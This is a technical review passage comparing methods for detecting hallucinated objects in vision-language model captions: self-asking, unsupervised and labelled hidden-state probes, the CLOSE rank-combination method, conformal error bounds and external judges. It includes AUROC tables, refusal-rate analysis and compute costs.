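The simplest alternative to a probe is a second question. To check whether the bench in a caption is real, a system can show the same model the image again, ask "Is there a bench in this image?", and compute

$$p=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}$$

from the model's next-token probabilities. This is self-asking, and it needs no training.

Wang and Lai used self-asking to check each object the first time a caption named it. Self-asking rejected 62% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucinated objects on COCO and 58% on AMBER. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it rejected 62% on COCO and 44% on AMBER. Across these two models and two others, it rejected only 1% to 9% of real objects.

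They compared it with a linear probe on the hidden state at the object's name, which they call the scorer and train without labels. These are the AUROCs on the test captions:

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | Qwen3-VL-8B, COCO | Qwen3-VL-8B, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone | 0.901 | 0.882 | 0.918 | 0.888 |
| Self-asking alone | 0.926 | 0.938 | 0.956 | 0.941 |
| Gain over self-asking from combining them | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.008 |

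Self-asking beats the scorer in every comparison, but the scorer was trained without labels. A linear probe trained with labels for about a thousand images roughly matches self-asking. On the development images, the probe averaged 0.919 on both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 0.916 and 0.930 for self-asking. Self-asking may also score higher because it shares some labelling mistakes with CHAIR, such as the "vessel sink".

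*Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a less favourable figure for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Deleting the hallucinated objects that the model denied when asked about them lowered the share of hallucinated mentions from 14.3% to 9.3%, which implies that the model denied only about 39% of them. The experiment covered only hallucinated objects, so it doesn't show how many real ones the same check would have deleted.

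Models sometimes write objects into a caption that they deny seeing when asked a moment later. To test whether the caption text causes this, Wang and Lai repeated the question with the caption so far included. The answer changed to "yes" for only 14% to 24% of the denied hallucinations, so the text explains part of the difference, but apparently not most of it. Including the caption also lowered AUROC by 0.006 to 0.027, which is a good reason to leave it out.

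### Training a scorer without labels

The scorer learns from four signals, each of which gives weak evidence about whether an object is hallucinated:

| Signal | What it measures | Layer in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Suspicious when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image dependence | How much the hidden state at the object's name changes when a grey image replaces the photograph | 12 | Low |
| Novelty | How far that hidden state is from its 10 nearest neighbours among mentions in other images | 14 | High |
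| Visual drift | How far the text has moved away from the image since the caption began | 24 | High |
| Hesitation | How widely the logit lens spreads its probability just before the object's name | 28 | High |

Visual drift is the least familiar of these. For each photograph, the method finds the six directions in which the image tokens' hidden states vary most and makes them the columns of a matrix $B$. The share of a hidden state $z$ that lies along these directions is

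$$v(z)=\frac{\lVert B^{\top}z\rVert^2}{\lVert z\rVert^2}$$

Drift is $v$ just before the caption starts minus $v$ just before the object's name. If the share falls from 0.30 to 0.18, the drift is 0.12.

The method then ranks all the collected mentions by each of the four signals and adds up each mention's ranks. It labels the most suspicious 12.5% of mentions as hallucinations and the least suspicious 50% as real, and ignores the rest. A logistic regression learns to predict these pseudo-labels from the hidden state at the object's name.

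The next step is self-training. The method ranks the mentions again, weighting the classifier's output at 80% and the original signals at 20%. It picks new pseudo-labels from that ranking, fits a new classifier, and repeats this for ten rounds. On Qwen3-VL-8B's COCO captions, AUROC rose from 0.783 for the four signals to 0.905 for the scorer. The scorer probably outperforms the signals because some of their mistakes cancel out when one linear classifier has to fit all the pseudo-labels.

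Training a probe without labels doesn't protect it from shortcuts, because mistakes that follow a pattern don't cancel out. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, visual drift hardly separates real objects from hallucinated ones at the same point in the caption, so it works mainly by detecting late mentions. Novelty is biased against rare objects. On AMBER, rare categories make up 5% to 8% of all mentions but 29% to 50% of the mentions novelty ranks as most suspicious, and more than half of these rare-category mentions refer to objects that are in the image.

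The scorer reaches 90% to 94% of the labelled probe's AUROC, but these percentages overstate how close the two are because guessing already scores 0.5. Measured as improvement over guessing, the scorer achieves about 88% of the labelled probe's gain for LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.870 against 0.919 AUROC) and about 81% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Collecting the pseudo-labels takes only 100 to 200 unlabelled images. Wang and Lai used labels to choose the layers, but placing the scorer anywhere between 40% and 60% of the model's depth lowers the combined detector's AUROC by at most 0.004.

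### Combining the two by rank

Probabilities from self-asking mean different things in different models. To refuse 35% of mentions, the threshold on $p$ has to be 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B. CLOSE, Wang and Lai's full method, therefore uses ranks. If $s$ is the scorer's output and $R$ is a value's rank among stored mentions, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the combined risk is

$$r=0.7\,R(1-p)+0.3\,R(s)$$

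Suppose self-asking ranks a bench at 0.75 and the scorer ranks it at 0.98, giving a combined risk of 0.82. A cup ranked at 0.82 by self-asking and 0.40 by the scorer has a combined risk of 0.69. The cup would be refused before the bench under self-asking alone, but after it under the combined score.

The scorer is most useful for hallucinations that the model affirms when asked. It ranked 68% to 82% of these among the riskiest 35% of mentions, compared with 17% to 29% of the real objects that the model affirmed.

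The practical gain is still small. At the same number of refusals, adding the scorer reduced the number of hallucinations let through on the COCO development images by 22 in total across four models (95% interval 6 to 39). On AMBER the reduction was 8, which could be due to chance.

### Why a quantile doesn't control errors

CLOSE refuses an object if its risk is above the $1-q$ quantile of the risks stored from earlier mentions. With $q=20\%$, it refuses anything riskier than 80% of those mentions. If every ordering of the new mentions and the $n$ stored ones is equally likely, the chance of a refusal is within $1/(n+1)$ of $q$. In 18 test runs, the refusal rate was within 3.3 percentage points of $q$.

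Ranking mentions by probability fails when too many values tie. In single precision, 55% of Qwen3-VL-8B's stored AMBER mentions had a probability of exactly 1, so a target of 50% would have led to 91% of mentions being refused. Reading the probabilities in double precision reduced the refused share to 49.5%.

The quantile fixes how many objects the system refuses, regardless of how many are hallucinated. If the system refuses 200 of 1,000 mentions, every refusal could be right when 260 mentions are hallucinated, but at least 150 must be wrong when only 50 are. The same effect occurs with real models. At $q=35\%$, the system refused 23% of the real objects mentioned by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which hallucinates about 16% of its objects, and 14% of those mentioned by Qwen3.5-9B, which hallucinates about 29%.

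Wrong refusals are also more common late in a caption. When self-asking alone refused 35% of mentions, it rejected 5% to 18% of real objects in the first fifth of the captions and 30% to 50% in the last fifth.

Bounding the error rate takes labels. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, split responses into single claims, asked the model whether each was true, and kept those with a high enough probability of "yes". They set the threshold on $n=400$ labelled responses. For each candidate threshold, they measured the average share of false claims among those kept and added a margin for sampling error:

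$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}\approx0.054\qquad\text{for }\delta=0.1$$

They chose the lowest threshold for which the total was at most 10%. Because they tried up to 20,000 thresholds, the bound that holds with 90% confidence is looser, at 17%.

The method removes many true claims to meet that bound. On LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of COCO images, it removed 97% of false claims, but only 41% of the claims it removed were false. A quarter of the responses lost every claim, and the method counts an empty response as free of errors.

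### Refusing one mention in five

When CLOSE refuses an object, it rolls the caption back and bans the object's name, just as it does in Wang and Lai's experiments with the probe alone. These are the results for 500 COCO images at $q=20\%$. The Qwen3-VL-8B counts leave out CHAIR's word-matching errors.

| | Original | Scorer only | Self-asking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B: hallucinated objects | 431 | 223 | 210 | 183 |
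| LLaVA-1.5-7B: real objects | 1,232 | 1,151 | 1,176 | 1,198 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B: running time | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B: hallucinated objects | 313 | 121 | 84 | 67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B: real objects | 1,212 | 1,128 | 1,165 | 1,173 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B: running time | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

The combination removes the most hallucinations and keeps the most real objects, with captions at most 4% shorter. Self-asking alone achieves most of this improvement. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the hallucinations that Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed in both image checks also fell, from 58 to 8.

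On AMBER, CLOSE reduced the share of hallucinated object mentions in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions to 2.2%, while the captions covered 50.3% of the annotated objects. Yang and colleagues' trained verifier reached 4.4% at almost the same coverage, 50.8%. The two systems also rewrite captions differently, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the detectors. On AMBER, CLOSE took 31% longer than ordinary generation for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 14% longer for Qwen3-VL-8B.

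Stricter settings remove many more real objects. Refusing half of all mentions left only 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 431 hallucinations on COCO, but also removed a third of the real objects it mentioned.

A system can check only the words it recognises as objects. On 500 other AMBER images, with $q=35\%$, checking AMBER's official vocabulary eliminated Qwen3-VL-8B's hallucinations within that vocabulary. But hallucinations outside it rose from 153 to 210, as the model replaced some banned objects with other invented ones. Extending the check to 21,451 nouns cut total hallucinations from 312 to 9, but also removed 24% of the real objects. Neither self-asking nor the scorer needs labels for the new nouns, whereas a supervised probe would have to generalise to objects that its labels don't cover.

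### Claims and whole answers

Self-asking is less reliable for claims that go beyond whether an object is present. Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested it on claims about everyday scenes, birds, cars, dogs and invoices, and found AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.82. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.70 on claims about COCO images, compared with 0.96 in Wang and Lai's test on objects. Different labels may explain part of this gap, but claims can also involve colours, counts and relations, which the model may misread both when it makes the claim and when it checks it.

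A hidden-state score, the cosine similarity between middle and late layers, reached only 0.49 to 0.58. It has no trained weights, so the result is weak evidence of how well trained probes work.

Trained probes clearly beat asking when the task is to judge a whole answer. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, trained probes on 20,000 labelled questions from one dataset and tested them on about 30,500 questions, most of them from six other datasets. These are the AUROCs, averaged over five models:

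| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.557 |
| Asking the model how confident it is | 0.656 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe on the response | 0.729 |
| Multilayer probe on the last query token | 0.766 |
| The same kind of probe, with blank images in training | 0.786 |

For the last method, Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran every training question a second time with a black image. When the model's original answer was correct, training penalised the probe unless it was more confident with the real image than with the black one. After training, the probe needs only the real image.

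The scores pool all seven datasets, so a probe can gain by recognising which kinds of question are hard. The probe is also trained on labels, which neither form of asking uses. Asking may also do worse here because the model has already answered a direct question, and asking again mostly leads it to repeat that judgement. After a caption, "Is there a bench?" would be a new and more direct question. CLOSE changed none of the 8,910 POPE answers from each model it was run on, because a yes/no answer names no object to check.

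### Reading hidden states during the second question

A system can also ask the question but read the model's hidden states instead of its answer. One developer has published two such probes on Hugging Face. *Verify Probe for LLaVA-1.5-7B (hallucination detection)* describes the smaller one. For each object, LLaVA gets a question such as "Is at least one bench visible in this image?", and the probe takes the hidden states from five layers at the position where the answer would begin. It subtracts the states that the same question produces without the image. A small network for each layer turns the difference into a probability, and the probe averages the five probabilities.

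*Verify Probe for LLaVA-1.5-13B (hallucination detection)* repeats this with the larger model on the same objects, all taken from the 7B model's captions. These are the average precisions on 7,548 held-out pairs of an image and an object:

| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own "yes" or "no" score | 0.718 | 0.740 |
| Probe on the states from writing the caption | 0.781 | not listed |
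| Probe on the states from the second question | 0.876 | 0.883 |

A separate judge with 122 billion parameters scored 0.826 on the same pairs, below both of the second-question probes.

The large gap between the first and last rows suggests that the hidden states contain much more information than the model's answer, but some of the gap comes from training. The probes were trained on 202,000 pairs labelled with COCO's annotations, and the test labels come from the same source, so the probes could learn which objects LLaVA tends to hallucinate and which ones COCO's annotators tend to miss. The judge had no such training. Comparing only mentions of the same word removes differences between objects, and the 7B probe's AUROC is then 0.937 and the judge's is 0.930. Most of the probe's lead may therefore come from learning how often each kind of object is labelled a hallucination.

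These results also come from one developer's model cards, the short descriptions posted with a download. The cards omit the judge's name and the base rate, and all the results are for COCO objects in one model's captions. The results are good evidence that the hybrid beats self-asking on data like its training data, but weak evidence that a 7B model with a probe is a better judge than a much larger model.

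The cards also reverse Wang and Lai's ranking, since the probe on the caption's hidden states beats self-asking. The most likely reason is the number of labels. Self-asking is better when there are none, the two perform equally well with about a thousand labelled images, and the probe is better with far more, at least on the kind of data it was trained on.

### Extra passes and access

| Check | Extra computation | Access needed | Labels needed |
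|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the prompt or the object's name | Almost none | Hidden states | Usually thousands |
| Model fine-tuned by Wu and colleagues | None | Weights for training, then output probabilities | Objects in 4,000 images |
| Self-asking | One short question per object | Output probabilities, or just the written answer | None, unless the error rate needs a bound |
| Probe on the second question | One question per object, with and without the image | Hidden states | 202,000 pairs |
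| External judge | A run of another model per object or answer | The image and the text | None |

Kogilathota and colleagues' probe on the last query token is the only check in the table that can stop an answer before the model starts generating it. Wu and colleagues' method adds no running time, but it requires 6 to 12 hours of fine-tuning on four data-centre graphics cards, and the user has to run the fine-tuned model.

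Self-asking takes little compute mainly because the system can process the image once and keep the results. For each question, LLaVA-1.5-7B then has to process only a few words, not its 576 image tokens again. At $q=20\%$, CLOSE used 3 to 4 questions per COCO image and 4 to 7 per AMBER image. A service that reprocesses the image for every question would need much more compute. The second-question probes need the state without the image, which depends only on the object's name, so a system could compute it once per name and reuse it.

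Probes can't be used on closed models, which don't expose their hidden states, but users can still ask the model to check its own output. This works even if the service hides its probabilities, because the user can read the "yes" or "no" answer. Without probabilities, however, there is no threshold to adjust, so the user can't change the share of hallucinations detected.

An external judge also works with closed models, since it needs nothing from the original model beyond its text, but it requires running a second model. At two bytes per weight, a judge with 122 billion parameters takes up about 244 GB of memory, compared with 14 GB for a 7B model. Using an external judge makes most sense for hallucinations that the original model confirms when prompted to check them, since a separately trained judge may not make the same mistake.
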